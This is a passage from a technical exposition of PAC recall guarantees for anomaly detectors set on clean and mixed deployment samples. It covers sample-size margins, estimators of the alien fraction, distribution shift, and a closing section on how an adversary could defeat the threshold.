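The table gives this margin for δ = 0.05.

| Items in each sample | α = 0.5 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.89 | over 1 |
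| 10,000 | 0.044 | 0.13 | 0.28 | over 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.014 | 0.042 | 0.089 | 0.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.29 |

To guarantee a recall of 1 − η, the user looks up the margin ε and runs the algorithm with q = η − ε. With 10,000 items in each sample and α = 0.5, the margin is 0.044, so a guarantee of 95% recall requires q = 0.006. With the same sample sizes and α = 0.1, the margin is 0.28, which exceeds the allowed miss rate of 0.05, so no valid q exists. Even with q = 0, the theorem guarantees at most 72% recall.

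Most of Liu and colleagues' experiments do not meet this requirement. Their benchmarks have at most 10,000 items per sample and an alien fraction of at most 0.4, which gives a margin of 0.059 at best. The theorem therefore could not have guaranteed 95% recall on any of the eight benchmark data sets. Of the 25 synthetic settings, only the one with α = 0.5 and 10,000 items meets the requirement. Many of the benchmark results came close to 95% recall, which is evidence that the algorithm works on those data, but the guarantee did not cover that level of recall.

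### Choosing q when there is room to choose

A user who can still collect data has to decide how to divide η between q and ε. Liu and colleagues explain in the 2018 paper that a q close to η keeps the threshold high and false alarms low, but leaves a tiny ε and so requires very large samples. A smaller q reduces the number of samples needed but lowers the threshold, which causes more false alarms. The best division depends on how quickly the false alarm rate rises as the threshold drops.

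The earlier bell-curve example, with score means 2 apart, illustrates the trade-off. The scientist has α = 0.2 and wants a guaranteed recall of 90%. The last two columns give the false alarm rate at the exact q quantile of the alien scores, first for that detector and then for a better one with means 4 apart.

| q | ε | Items in each sample | False alarms, means 2 apart | False alarms, means 4 apart |
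|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 21,800 | 63% | 4.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 70,800 | 36% | 0.9% |
| 0.07 | 0.03 | 197,000 | 30% | 0.6% |
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 1.77 million | 25% | 0.4% |

With the weaker detector, moving from 21,800 to 70,800 items nearly halves the false alarms, which could be worth the effort if a scientist has to examine each one. Moving on to 1.77 million items lowers the false alarm rate by only 11 more points. With the better detector, the smallest sample already gives under 5% false alarms, so there seems to be little reason to collect more. Although the detector's quality does not appear in the theorem, a good detector reduces the data needed by making a small q practical.

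### How much of the margin is real

The theorem has to hold for every detector and every pair of score distributions, so for any particular detector it overstates the error. The ordinary variance of the estimate shows by how much. At a fixed score x, the deployment share F̂m(x) has variance Fm(1 − Fm)/n and the clean share F̂0(x) has variance F0(1 − F0)/n. The samples are independent, so the variance of the estimated alien share is

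Var(F̂a) = [Fm(1 − Fm) + (1 − α)²·F0(1 − F0)] / (α²n)

Suppose α = 0.1, each sample has 10,000 items, and the threshold has a 5% miss rate and a 1.4% false alarm rate, which is close to the exact false alarm rate in the synthetic data. Then F0 = 0.986, Fm = 0.892, and the standard error is 0.033. Under a normal approximation, the estimate is too low by more than 0.054 in 5% of draws. The theorem's margin is 0.28, about five times as large.

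The gap comes from the numerator of the variance, F(1 − F). The uniform band allows for errors in the middle of a CDF's range, where F(1 − F) is 0.25. At a good detector's threshold, nearly all nominal items score below τ, so F0(1 − F0) is close to zero and Fm(1 − Fm) is about α. The variance is then roughly 1/(αn), which grows much more slowly than 1/(α²n) as aliens become rarer.

The table compares the sample size the theorem requires with the sample size at which 1.645 standard errors equal 0.05. The approximation keeps the false alarm rate at 1.4%.

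| α | Items in each sample, Theorem 1 | Items in each sample, approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7,900 | 1,100 |
| 0.2 | 70,800 | 4,600 |
| 0.1 | 315,000 | 11,600 |
| 0.01 | 34.6 million | 393,000 |

The approximate requirement grows 34-fold as α falls from 0.1 to 0.01, compared with tenfold if it scaled as 1/α. For small α and a small false alarm rate f, the variance is roughly (α + 2f)/(α²n). While aliens are more common than false alarms, the α in the numerator dominates and the requirement grows roughly as 1/α. At α = 0.01, the 1.4% of nominal items above the threshold outnumber the aliens, and their noise brings back the 1/α² growth, although with a much smaller constant. With a poor detector, whose bell curves are 2 apart and whose false alarm rate is 36%, the approximate requirement at α = 0.01 rises to about 5 million items.

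These figures can help plan a study, but they can't replace the guarantee. They apply to a threshold fixed in advance, while Algorithm 1 searches for its threshold. They also depend on F0 and Fa at the threshold, which the user can only estimate from the same two samples.

### The check against experiments

Liu and colleagues measured how loose Theorem 1 is on their synthetic data. For each combination of α and n, they found the miss rate that 95 of the 100 runs did not exceed. They subtracted q from this rate to get the margin the algorithm achieved, then put that margin into Theorem 1 to get n*, the sample size the theorem would have required for the same performance. If the theorem were exact, n* would equal n.

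The table shows the results for the Isolation Forest with 10,000 items in each sample and q = 0.05. The achieved margins follow from the reported n*.

| α | n* | n*/n | Margin achieved | Margin in Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9,309,633 | 931 | 0.096 | over 1 |
| 0.05 | 1,553,411 | 155 | 0.046 | 0.58 |
| 0.10 | 861,861 | 86 | 0.030 | 0.28 |
| 0.20 | 776,090 | 78 | 0.015 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 379,279 | 38 | 0.007 | 0.044 |

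With the LODA detector, n*/n at the same sample size ranges from 69 at α = 0.5 to 831 at α = 0.01, so the looseness isn't specific to the Isolation Forest.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the theory is "fairly loose" and becomes tighter as n grows. The tightening holds only roughly. At α = 0.01 the ratio falls from 2,750 with 100 items to 931 with 10,000, but at α = 0.2 it is 87 with 100 items, 243 with 500 and 78 with 10,000. Some of this variation is probably noise, because each n* depends on about the fifth-worst of 100 runs.

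A small n is still unsafe even though the theorem is loose. With α = 0.01 and 100 items, n* is 275,039, but that figure is calculated for the achieved margin of 0.56. With a margin that large, about one run in twenty caught less than 39% of the aliens.

The ratios probably also exaggerate the looseness, because each synthetic deployment sample seems to have contained exactly αn aliens, while in the theorem's setting the number varies. With 10,000 items and α = 0.1, the number would typically differ from 1,000 by 30. The algorithm always assumes 1,000, so this difference would cause an error of 3 points. The reported 95% interval around average recall at that setting is ±0.003, which matches the variance formula's prediction for a fixed number of aliens. The formula predicts ±0.006 if the number varies.

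If that reading is right, the experiments left out one of the main sources of error in real use. Correcting for it with the variance formula divides n* by about 4 at α = 0.1 and by about 7 at α = 0.5. The theorem's sample size would then be roughly 20 times too large at α = 0.1 and 5 times too large at α = 0.5, which agrees fairly well with the approximate sample sizes above.

### Could a better theorem need much less?

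A sharper proof can't remove the 1/α² growth for all detectors, as a simple case shows. Suppose that α = 0.1 and that about half of the deployment items score below u. The user wants to know whether the miss rate at u is 5% or 15%. These differ by 10% of the aliens, which is one percentage point of the deployment sample. Suppose also that the aliens on each side of u are spread out just like the nominal items on that side. Then the scores distinguish the two cases only through the number that fall below u. Telling the cases apart with a 5% chance of error either way takes about 27,000 deployment items, even if the user knows F0 exactly. At α = 0.01 it takes 2.7 million.

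With F0 known exactly, the argument behind Theorem 1 requires 74,000 and 7.4 million deployment items for a margin of 5 points. So for a detector whose threshold falls among the bulk of the nominal items, the theorem's method is within a factor of three of the best possible. Only a bound that uses the detector's score distributions could greatly reduce the number of items needed. The local version of the inequality, which Reeve proved, would do this in part.

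Results on related problems support the same rate. *Multidimensional two-component Gaussian mixtures detection* (2015) studies tests for whether a sample from a bell-shaped distribution also contains a small share of items from a shifted copy. If the shift is bounded, no test can reliably detect a share below order 1/√n in a sample of n items, so detecting a share α takes on the order of 1/α² items. *Parameter recovery in two-component contamination mixtures* (2016) proves lower bounds on the error of any estimate of the share and the shift, for shares down to order 1/√n, and its own method matches these bounds up to logarithmic factors. Both results leave out constants, which depend heavily on the size of the shift, so they are little help in judging whether 34.6 million could be 5 million.

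The dependence on ε is supported by results on positive-unlabeled learning, in which an algorithm learns a classifier from examples of one class and an unlabeled mixture. The clean and deployment samples have this structure, with nominal items as the positive class. Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, prove that when the learner knows the classes are equally common, both samples have to be of order 1/ε² in general. Order 1/ε is enough if some available classifier separates the classes perfectly.

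Mansouri and Ben-David bound a classifier's total error, while Theorem 1 bounds only the misses, so the two results don't match exactly. Their lower bound also requires a family of classifiers with a VC dimension (a measure of how many different labelings a family can produce) of at least 4, so it doesn't cover thresholds on a single score, which have a VC dimension of 1. It fixes the class shares at one half, so it doesn't apply when aliens are rare.

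### Dividing a fixed budget between the two samples

Theorem 1 assumes two samples of the same size. The 2022 paper drops this assumption and asks how to divide a total of N items between n0 clean items and nm deployment items. The failure probability also has two parts, δ0 for the clean sample and δm for the deployment sample, which add up to δ. Adding the worst errors as before gives

ε = (1/α)·√( ln(2/δm) / (2nm) ) + ((1 − α)/α)·√( ln(2/δ0) / (2n0) )

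Theorem 2 states that this function is convex in nm and δm, so it has a single lowest value that a numerical search can find reliably. For any fixed δm, the best ratio of the sample sizes has a formula:

nm / n0 = (1 − α)^(−2/3) · ( ln(2/δm) / ln(2/δ0) )^(1/3)

When the user splits δ equally, the second factor is 1 and the ratio is (1 − α)^(−2/3). When aliens are rare, the weights 1/α and (1 − α)/α in the formula for ε are nearly equal, so the two samples should be almost the same size. When the deployment sample is mostly aliens, the user subtracts little and needs fewer clean items.

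| α | Deployment share of the budget | Reduction in ε compared with equal samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 14% |

Liu and colleagues also search for the best way to divide δ between the two samples. The best division doesn't depend on N, and they find that an equal split is close to optimal unless α is large. At α = 0.9, moving most of δ to the deployment sample lowers ε by about another 3%.

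Equal samples are nearly optimal for the alien fractions that matter in practice, so the theorem is mostly useful for showing that the division matters little. It can't make up for a shortage of data. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with a budget of a billion items, which still leaves a margin of 0.13 points at α = 0.1.

Theorem 2 assumes that clean and deployment items cost the same, which is rarely true. An expert has to confirm each clean item, while deployment items accumulate as people use the system. If a clean item costs c times as much as a deployment item, the same calculation multiplies the best ratio of deployment to clean items by c^(2/3). With c = 10 and α = 0.1, the best ratio is about five deployment items for every clean one. A margin of 5 points then requires 159,000 clean and 793,000 deployment items, and the total cost is 31% lower than with equal sample sizes.

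With unlimited clean data, as in the mixtures that Patra and Sen study, the clean term disappears. At α = 0.1 the requirement falls from 315,000 items to about 74,000 deployment items, because only one empirical CDF still has an error and all of δ is available for it. At α = 0.01 it falls from 34.6 million to 7.4 million. Knowing the nominal distribution perfectly therefore reduces the requirement by less than a factor of five, and the requirement still grows as 1/α².

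At α = 0.1, a margin of 5 points requires about 60,000 clean items, no matter how many deployment items the user has. A system that processes millions of items a day could collect the deployment sample within an hour but still lack the clean sample, which has to come from experts.

### What to do when aliens are rare

Liu and colleagues (2018) note that in fraud detection, α may be very small and the deployment sample has to be very large. They add that a lower recall may be acceptable in some applications when aliens are rare, since fewer of them turn up. The formula supports this, because the sample size depends on α and ε almost entirely through their product, αε, which is the margin as a share of all items instead of a share of the aliens. At α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the product is 0.5% of all items, and the guarantee requires 315,000 items. At α = 0.01, the same 0.5% corresponds to ε =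 0.5, and the guarantee requires 346,000. About the same amount of data therefore gives the same limit on undetected aliens per thousand items, whatever the alien fraction.

That helps if the harm is proportional to the number of misses, as it might be in the insect survey, but not if one missed alien can cause a disaster. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases the only options are to collect more data or accept more false alarms.

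They also suggest enriching the deployment sample to contain more aliens than ordinary use would produce. This is possible because recall does not depend on the alien fraction in later use. Raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the requirement from 34.6 million items to 315,000. The scientist might, for example, collect her deployment sample at sites where unfamiliar species are common. But the known species at those sites must have the same scores as in the clean sample, and the unfamiliar species must occur in the same proportions relative to one another as elsewhere. She also still has to know what fraction of the enriched sample is alien.

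## Estimating the alien fraction from the data

Algorithm 1 needs a value for α, and the scientist may not have a good guess. Without further assumptions, her two samples give only a lower bound on α.

### Why many fractions fit the same data

In the worked example with four candidate scores, each sample had 1,000 items and α was 0.2. The table repeats the subtraction with other values of the assumed alien fraction, α'. Each entry is the estimated share of aliens that score at or below the score at the top of the column.

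| Assumed fraction, α' | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −82% | −88% | −86% | −81% |
| 0.2 | −1% | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 26% | 31% | 35% | 39% |
| 1 | 64% | 72% | 78% | 81% |

An assumed alien fraction of 0.1 can't be right. It implies that the deployment sample has 900 nominal items. About 720 of those should score at or below 0.50, but only 638 items of any kind do. The rows for 0.3 and 1 look normal, with shares between 0 and 100% that rise with the score.

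More data would not exclude them. For any α' above α, Liu and colleagues write down an alien distribution that reproduces Fm exactly:

F'a(x) = ((α' − α)·F0(x) + α·Fa(x)) / α'

Setting α' = 0.3 amounts to counting 100 of the 800 nominal insects in a catch of 1,000 as aliens. A third of the aliens then have scores distributed exactly like those of the known species. The scientist may find that implausible but can't rule it out from the scores. With α' = 1, every item in the deployment sample is an alien and F'a equals Fm. Statisticians call α not identifiable because even perfect knowledge of F0 and Fm doesn't determine it.

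### The smallest compatible fraction

Most methods therefore estimate α0 instead, the smallest fraction γ for which (Fm − (1 − γ)·F0)/γ is a valid CDF. Using α0 means attributing as much of the deployment sample as possible to the known categories.

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, prove that such a smallest fraction always exists and that only one alien distribution goes with it. They call an alien distribution "proper" if it is not itself a mixture of the nominal distribution and something else. If the aliens are proper, α0 equals α. Otherwise α0 is smaller. When the scores have densities f0 and fa, the relation is

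α0 = α · (1 − the lowest value of fa(x)/f0(x))

so the two fractions agree if aliens become vanishingly rare, relative to nominal items, somewhere in the range of scores. In the bell-curve example with means 2 apart, the ratio fa/f0 is e^(2x − 2), which approaches zero at low scores, so α0 = α = 0.2. In a finite sample, the scientist has to look where there are enough insects. Below a score of −1, where 16% of the nominal insects lie, the subtraction gives an alien fraction of at least 0.198. If the means are only 1 apart, the same calculation gives 0.171, and she would need to go to lower scores, with fewer insects, to get closer to 0.2.

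The value of α0 also depends on the detector. Any way of splitting the items into nominal and alien also splits their scores, so α0 for the scores is never larger than α0 for the items, and it can be much smaller. If the detector scores at random, F0 and Fm are identical and α0 is zero, whatever the true α.

Entering α0 when it is smaller than α reduces recall. Suppose α is 0.2 and α0 is 0.15, so a quarter of the aliens score exactly like nominal items. If the threshold misses 5% of the other aliens and flags 10% of nominal items, it also misses 90% of this quarter, which brings the total miss rate to about 26%.

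### Lower bounds exist, but upper bounds do not

The deployment sample must contain at least the nominal items, so Fm(x) ≥ (1 − α)·F0(x), and therefore α ≥ 1 − Fm(x)/F0(x) at every score x. Blanchard and colleagues turn this inequality into a confidence bound by allowing for the largest likely error, t, in each empirical share:

α ≥ 1 − (F̂m(x) + t) / (F̂0(x) − t)

The error limit holds at all scores at once, so the user can choose the score that gives the highest bound. In the worked example, t is 4.7 percentage points at 95% confidence. Of the four scores, 0.55 gives the highest bound, so the scientist can conclude that at least 9.9% of the deployment items are aliens. With 100,000 items in each sample and the same shares, the bound would be 19.2%.

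Blanchard and colleagues state the result for any family of classifiers with a known uniform error limit, not just thresholds on one score. They let the family grow richer to obtain an estimator that converges to α0 for every pair of distributions. The lower bound also provides a statistical test, since a value above zero shows with the chosen confidence that the deployment sample contains aliens.

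The recall guarantee still holds if the user enters an α' above α, provided the detector is admissible. The nominal items that the algorithm then counts as aliens score no higher overall than the real aliens, so the threshold tends to come out lower, which protects recall. An α' below α puts the threshold too high, so a user who does not know α exactly needs an upper bound on it. An upper confidence bound is a rule that computes from the two samples a number that is at least α with, say, 95% probability, whatever the nominal and proper alien distributions. A rule that always returns 1 is valid but useless. Blanchard and colleagues prove that any valid rule returns a value below 1 in at most 5% of draws if the nominal distribution has regions of arbitrarily small positive probability. Every distribution with a continuous part has such regions.

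A slightly simplified version of the proof uses two rivers. In the first, one insect in five is an alien. Suppose that a rule returns a value below 1 in more than 5% of draws from this river. In the second river, every insect in the deployment sample is an alien. These aliens have the same distribution as the first river's whole mix, except that their measurements never fall in one tiny region. That region holds one in a billion of the first river's insects, some of them nominal. Because the second river's aliens never fall there, they are proper, and the true fraction in that river is 1.

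In a deployment sample of 10,000 insects, the chance that the first river yields even one insect from the tiny region is about 1 in 100,000. Without such an insect, the two rivers produce the same samples. So the rule returns a value below 1 almost as often in the second river as in the first, and making the region smaller can keep this rate above 5%. Every value below 1 is wrong in the second river, so the rule is not valid.

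A corollary shows that if the set of possible items is infinite, any estimator, even one that makes no confidence claim, has a worst-case average error of at least one sixth, or about 17 percentage points, at any sample sizes. This is consistent with the convergence result because the estimate approaches α0 for each fixed pair of distributions, but no sample size is large enough for all pairs.

Despite the theorem, a useful upper bound on α0 is possible if only finitely many different items can occur. Rounding the anomaly scores to a few values would meet this condition, but the bound would then be on α0 for the rounded scores, which can be well below α. The theorem is also limited to unlabeled samples, so it does not rule out a bound obtained by having an expert label a random part of the deployment sample.

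In 2018, Liu and colleagues called estimating a tight upper bound on α an important problem for future research and wrote, "We believe this is possible". By 2022, Liu and colleagues had cited the 2010 impossibility result and concluded that no useful upper bound can be estimated in their setting without assumptions on the distributions. They kept the guarantee for users whose domain knowledge gives them a sound upper bound, and tested estimators for everyone else.

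### Nine estimators

All nine estimate α0, and most of them rely on the pattern in the table above, where a fraction that is too small gives an impossible alien distribution.

Four of the estimators are variants of a method by Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), which uses a kernel, a measure of similarity between items, to represent each distribution as a point in a high-dimensional space. Subtracting the nominal part for a given γ moves the deployment sample's point directly away from the clean sample's point, and a smaller γ moves it further. If γ is too small, it ends up far from every point that represents a real distribution. KM1 sets a limit on that distance, and KM2 sets a limit on how fast the distance changes with γ. Liu and colleagues applied each to the raw features and to the anomaly scores.

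Two estimators follow Scott (2015) and use an ROC curve. Each trains a classifier to tell the deployment sample from the clean sample, one with a random forest and the other with kernel logistic regression. The curve plots the share of the deployment sample flagged against the share of the clean sample flagged at every threshold. The slope of the line from a point on the curve to the corner (1, 1) is Fm(x)/F0(x), the ratio in the lower bound above. The estimate of α is one minus the smallest slope.

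The seventh estimator uses Patra and Sen's distance. For each candidate fraction γ, it measures the distance between the alien CDF obtained by subtraction and the closest valid CDF, which it finds by isotonic regression and clipping. As the samples grow, γ times this distance shrinks to zero if γ is at least α0 and stays positive if γ is smaller. Lin and Long (2020) adapted the method to an unknown F0 and applied it to the output of a random forest.

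The "spy" method comes from Bing Liu and colleagues (2002). It hides some clean items, the spies, in the deployment sample and trains a random forest to separate that sample from the remaining clean items. The forest's probabilities that the spies are clean indicate what probabilities to expect for nominal items in the deployment sample. Deployment items with clearly lower probabilities count as reliable aliens. A second forest learns to separate these from the clean sample, and the estimate is the share of the deployment sample that it labels alien. The method does not subtract nominal items that the second forest mislabels.

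Liu and colleagues designed the ninth themselves. Patra and Sen's distance is never exactly zero in a finite sample, so they use resampling to find out how large it should be when γ is right:

1. Go through γ = 0.005, 0.010 and so on up to 1.
2. For each γ, compute the distance between the subtracted CDF and its repaired version, and multiply it by γ.
3. Create many artificial deployment samples by drawing nominal items from the clean sample, with replacement, and aliens from the repaired CDF, in the proportions that γ implies. Compute the same distance for each.
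4. Return the first γ whose real distance lies between the 25% and 75% quantiles of the artificial distances. If there is none, return 1.

They describe the choice of quantiles as entirely heuristic. A higher upper quantile would let the search stop earlier and give smaller estimates.

### How the estimators performed

The first test used the same kind of synthetic data as the earlier experiments, with α at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, up to 1,000 items in each sample and 100 repetitions. These data are a favorable case because the density of aliens at the center of the nominal distribution is less than a millionth of the density of nominal items, so α0 is practically equal to α.

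| Estimator | Tendency on synthetic data |
|---|---|
| KM1 and KM2 on raw features | Too high, severely so when α and the samples are small |
| KM1 and KM2 on anomaly scores | Too high, but slightly better |
| ROC slope, with either classifier | Too low |
| Patra and Sen's distance on random forest output | No clear direction reported |
| Spy method | Does not approach the true value as samples grow |
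| Bootstrap version of Patra and Sen | Too high |

Every method's estimate except the spy method's moved toward the true α with more data. For recall, the direction of the error matters more than its size, because overestimates cause false alarms while underestimates, such as those from the ROC estimators, reduce recall. Taking the smallest of many noisy slopes should push the ROC estimates up, so their low values suggest that the classifiers did not isolate a region free of aliens.

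For the second test, Liu and colleagues combined the estimators with Algorithm 1 on six data sets from the University of California, Irvine, using samples of 802 to 10,000 items and the same three values of α. They left out the four kernel variants because these need a lot of computation. They ran each of the other five estimators in two configurations, setting the threshold on either Isolation Forest scores or the classifier's output.

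The spy method consistently overestimated α and caused many false alarms. The other four methods performed similarly to one another. On the larger data sets, their estimates were closer to the true α, recall was closer to 95%, and the false alarm rate was closer to the rate obtained with the true α. Liu and colleagues call the combination an effective approach for real-world data. They tested it only at alien fractions of 10% or more, so it is unclear how well it works for rarer aliens, for which the threshold is hardest to set. The estimate must also be very accurate, since Liu and colleagues found in separate experiments that an α' too high by one percentage point or less could raise the false alarm rate by up to 25 points.

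Covertype, a forest cover data set, was the exception. The bootstrap method seriously underestimated α on it when using Isolation Forest scores, while the other estimators, which used classifier output, still did well. Isolation Forest hardly separates aliens from nominal items on these data. Even with the true α and a 95% recall target, it raised false alarms on 79% to 85% of nominal items.

The reported rates show why an estimate based on those scores comes out low. With α at 0.4 and a 98% target, 7.4% of nominal items and 2.2% of aliens scored at or below the threshold. An alien was therefore about 30% as likely as a nominal item to score in the range where aliens should be rarest. If that ratio stays near 30% at even lower scores, α0 is about 0.28 instead of 0.4. A better detector could close that gap, but more data from the same detector would not.

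### From an estimate to a threshold

Liu and colleagues recommend computing three estimates: their bootstrap version, Patra and Sen's distance on random forest output, and the ROC slope with a random forest. They recommend using the bootstrap estimate if the three are similar and the ROC slope otherwise. If background knowledge suggests that some detector or classifier works well for the problem, they advise using its scores to estimate α and especially to set the threshold.

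This rule would have worked well on Covertype. But the ROC slope estimate tended to be too low on the synthetic data, so switching to it when the estimates disagree tends to reduce recall. A user who mainly wants to avoid missing aliens could take the largest of the three estimates and accept more false alarms.

The two-stage procedure has no PAC guarantee under either rule. The guarantee requires the true α or, with an admissible detector, an α' that is certain to be at least α. An estimate can fall below α by chance or because α0 is below α, and the theorem does not bound the loss of recall in either case.

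### A finite-sample bound under an extra assumption

Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, estimate the nominal share, 1 − α, in positive-unlabeled learning and give a finite-sample bound for their estimator. They train a classifier to tell clean items from deployment items. Their method, Best Bin Estimation, takes the region of items that the classifier rates as most like the clean sample, then divides the fraction of the deployment sample in this region by the fraction of the clean sample in it. The ROC method uses the same ratio, but Best Bin Estimation chooses the region by minimizing the ratio plus a margin for sampling error, which avoids regions with very few items.

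If the best region contains a share s of the nominal items, the error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

(1/s) · ( √(ln(4/δ)/nm) + √(ln(4/δ)/n0) )

where nm and n0 are again the numbers of deployment and clean items. This holds for α itself if the region contains no aliens. If the region does contain some, the estimate of α can be too low by a further amount, up to α times the ratio of the alien share to the nominal share in the region. So impurity biases the estimate in the direction that costs recall.

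Garg and colleagues argue that an almost pure region is common in practice, and they report better estimates than earlier methods on image and text data. In one experiment with a neural network on photographs, longer training made the region less pure. To counter this, they alternate between estimating the nominal share and retraining without the deployment items that look most nominal.

The assumption of a pure region would also supply the missing upper bound. Suppose the scientist knows that no alien scores at or below 0.50. Then 1 − α is exactly Fm(0.50)/F0(0.50), and the error limit t gives

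α ≤ 1 − (F̂m(0.50) − t) / (F̂0(0.50) + t)

With the shares from the worked example, this is 30% for samples of 1,000 and 21.3% for samples of 100,000. She can use the result as α' and set the threshold on the same two samples, because the error limit already covers every score and every α'. If the detector is admissible and each sample has 100,000 items, the miss rate is at most q plus about 4 percentage points, with 95% probability.

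That guarantee depends on her being right that no aliens score at or below 0.50. If 10% of them did, the same calculation with 100,000 items would give about 18.6%, below the true 20%. If those aliens' scores had the same distribution in that range as the nominal items' scores, the two samples would not reveal the mistake.

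## Deployment data that break the assumptions

A user who knows α exactly and collects huge samples can still miss many aliens, because Theorem 1 also assumes that the aliens keep coming from one distribution, that the known categories look the same in both samples, and that the detector was not trained on the clean items used to set the threshold. The user controls only the last of these.

### When the kinds of aliens change

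Suppose the scientist has the bell-curve detector, with mean scores of 0 for nominal insects and 2 for aliens, and a threshold of 0.355 for 95% recall. The next year, a new species that closely resembles a known one makes up a quarter of the aliens, and its scores have a mean of 0.5. The system misses 44% of the new species' specimens, so the overall miss rate for aliens rises from 5% to 15%.

She probably won't notice. In a catch of 1,000 insects with 200 aliens, the expected number of alarms falls from 479 to 459, but the number varies by about 16 between catches. A drop in the alien fraction from 20% to 17% would have the same effect. Examining the alarms doesn't help, because the missed insects are all below the threshold. She would have to examine insects that raised no alarm. In a random sample of 200 of these, she should find about 11 aliens instead of the usual 4.

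The remedy is to collect a new deployment sample that includes the new species and run the algorithm again. The guarantee then covers the new mix of aliens, though still only on average and not for each species. Getting back to 95% recall requires lowering the threshold to −0.43, which raises the false alarm rate from 36% to 67%.

### When only the alien fraction changes

If only the alien fraction changes later, recall stays the same, because it depends only on Fa and the threshold. The false alarm rate also stays the same as long as the distribution of nominal items doesn't change.

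What does change is the share of alarms that are real. If f is the false alarm rate, that share is

α·recall / (α·recall + (1 − α)·f)

The table shows this share at 95% recall for the detector above and for a better one, with mean scores 4 apart and a false alarm rate of 0.9%.

| Alien fraction in use | Real alarms, means 2 apart | Real alarms, means 4 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 96% |
| 10% | 23% | 92% |
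| 2% | 5% | 68% |
| 0.2% | 0.5% | 17% |

With the weaker detector and an alien fraction of 2%, the scientist examines 373 insects out of every 1,000 to find 19 aliens. The recall guarantee still holds, but she may well stop checking the alarms. If a user enriches the deployment sample with aliens, the threshold carries over to ordinary use, but a smaller share of the alarms will be real there than in the enriched sample.

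### When the known categories shift

The subtraction assumes that nominal items in the deployment sample follow F0, the distribution of the clean scores. Suppose they follow a different distribution, G0. The mixture is then Fm = (1 − α)·G0 + α·Fa, while the algorithm still subtracts (1 − α)·F0. With unlimited data it computes

F̂a(x) = Fa(x) + ((1 − α)/α)·(G0(x) − F0(x))

If the nominal scores have moved up, G0 is below F0 and the estimated miss rate is too low. At α = 0.1 the multiplier is 9, so a shift that moves 1% of nominal items from below the threshold to above it lowers the estimate by 9 percentage points. The algorithm then accepts a threshold that is estimated to miss 5% of aliens but actually misses 14%.

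| α | Multiplier, (1 − α)/α | True miss rate after a one-point shift, q = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 14% |
| 0.05 | 19 | 24% |
| 0.01 | 99 | up to 100% |

Larger samples don't help, because they only bring the estimate closer to the wrong value. Even a very small change can raise the miss rate substantially. In the bell-curve example with means 2 apart and α = 0.1, moving every nominal score up by 0.05 standard deviations raises it from 5% to 16%.

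A shift toward lower scores makes the estimate too high, which lowers the threshold and only adds false alarms. Unfortunately, upward shifts seem more likely. The detector gives high scores to items unlike the clean data, so a new camera, season or growth stage would tend to raise the scores of known species.

The distribution of scores can shift when only the proportions of the species change. Suppose 98% of mayflies and 88% of stoneflies score below some threshold. If the clean sample contains equal numbers of each, 93% of its items score below the threshold. If the river's known insects are 40% mayflies and 60% stoneflies, the true figure is 92%, which is the one-point shift from the table. Liu and colleagues describe the clean sample as curated, labeled data, and people who curate data often choose the number of items per category for convenience.

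Detector quality does not appear in Theorem 1, but it matters a lot when the assumptions are slightly wrong, because a good detector limits this kind of damage. Suppose the scores within each species stay the same and no known species is more than ρ times as common in deployment as in the clean sample. If a share f of clean items scores above the threshold, at most ρ·f of the nominal deployment items do, so the shift at the threshold is at most (ρ − 1)·f. With ρ = 2 and α = 0.1, a detector with f = 0.1% loses at most 0.9 points of recall, while one with f = 1% can lose 9 points.

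A user who suspects a shift can also raise the assumed fraction α'. To cancel an upward shift of s at the threshold, α' must exceed α by (1 − α)·s/(F0 − Fa), with both CDFs evaluated at the threshold. In the bell-curve example, a one-point shift at α = 0.1 requires an α' of about 0.115. Raising α' treats the displaced nominal items as extra aliens, which causes more false alarms. It works only if the user has some idea of how large the shift is.

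### Training and scoring on the same clean items

Scoring the same clean items that the detector was trained on creates the same error, even if nothing in the world has changed. If training makes those items look more ordinary than fresh ones, so that 97% of them fall below the threshold instead of 96%, F̂0 is one point too high. At α = 0.1, this again adds 9 points to the miss rate. A neural network that has nearly memorized its training data could produce a much larger gap.

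In the forest experiments, Liu and colleagues removed most of this error by scoring each clean item only with trees that had not trained on it. These scores average fewer trees than the deployment scores, so they should be slightly more spread out. If the threshold lies above most nominal scores, the extra spread puts a few too many clean scores above it, which lowers the threshold and protects recall. The theorem doesn't cover dependence between the clean scores, and the experiments don't isolate its effect.

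For Tiny ImageNet, Liu and colleagues trained a neural network on the 200 nominal classes and took the clean scores from separate validation images. This fits the theorem as long as they did not use those images to train or choose the network.

Setting aside clean data for training makes the margin slightly larger. With 100,000 items in each sample, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 8.9 points. It grows to 10.6 points if the user trains on half of the clean items, and to 9.1 points if the user trains on a tenth, although a detector trained on fewer items may cause more false alarms.

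A classifier that learned to separate the clean sample from the deployment sample has trained on both, so the user needs held-out items from both before the theorem applies to its scores.

### Aliens chosen by an adversary

Liu and colleagues rule out a PAC guarantee against an adversary who chooses the aliens. They write that such settings need a different kind of safety guarantee, but they don't propose one.

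An attacker can defeat the method after the user sets the threshold. At 95% recall, the detector misses 5% of the aliens, and an attacker who learns by trial and error which ones it misses can send only those, reducing recall to zero.

The attacker can also interfere earlier, while the user is collecting the deployment sample. Suppose he sends 19 conspicuous items for every subtle one. The subtle items make up 5% of the aliens, so with q = 0.05 the algorithm can set its threshold above all their scores and still detect 95% of the aliens in the sample. If he then stops sending the conspicuous items, that threshold misses all the aliens that remain. Knowing α exactly and having unlimited data would not prevent this.

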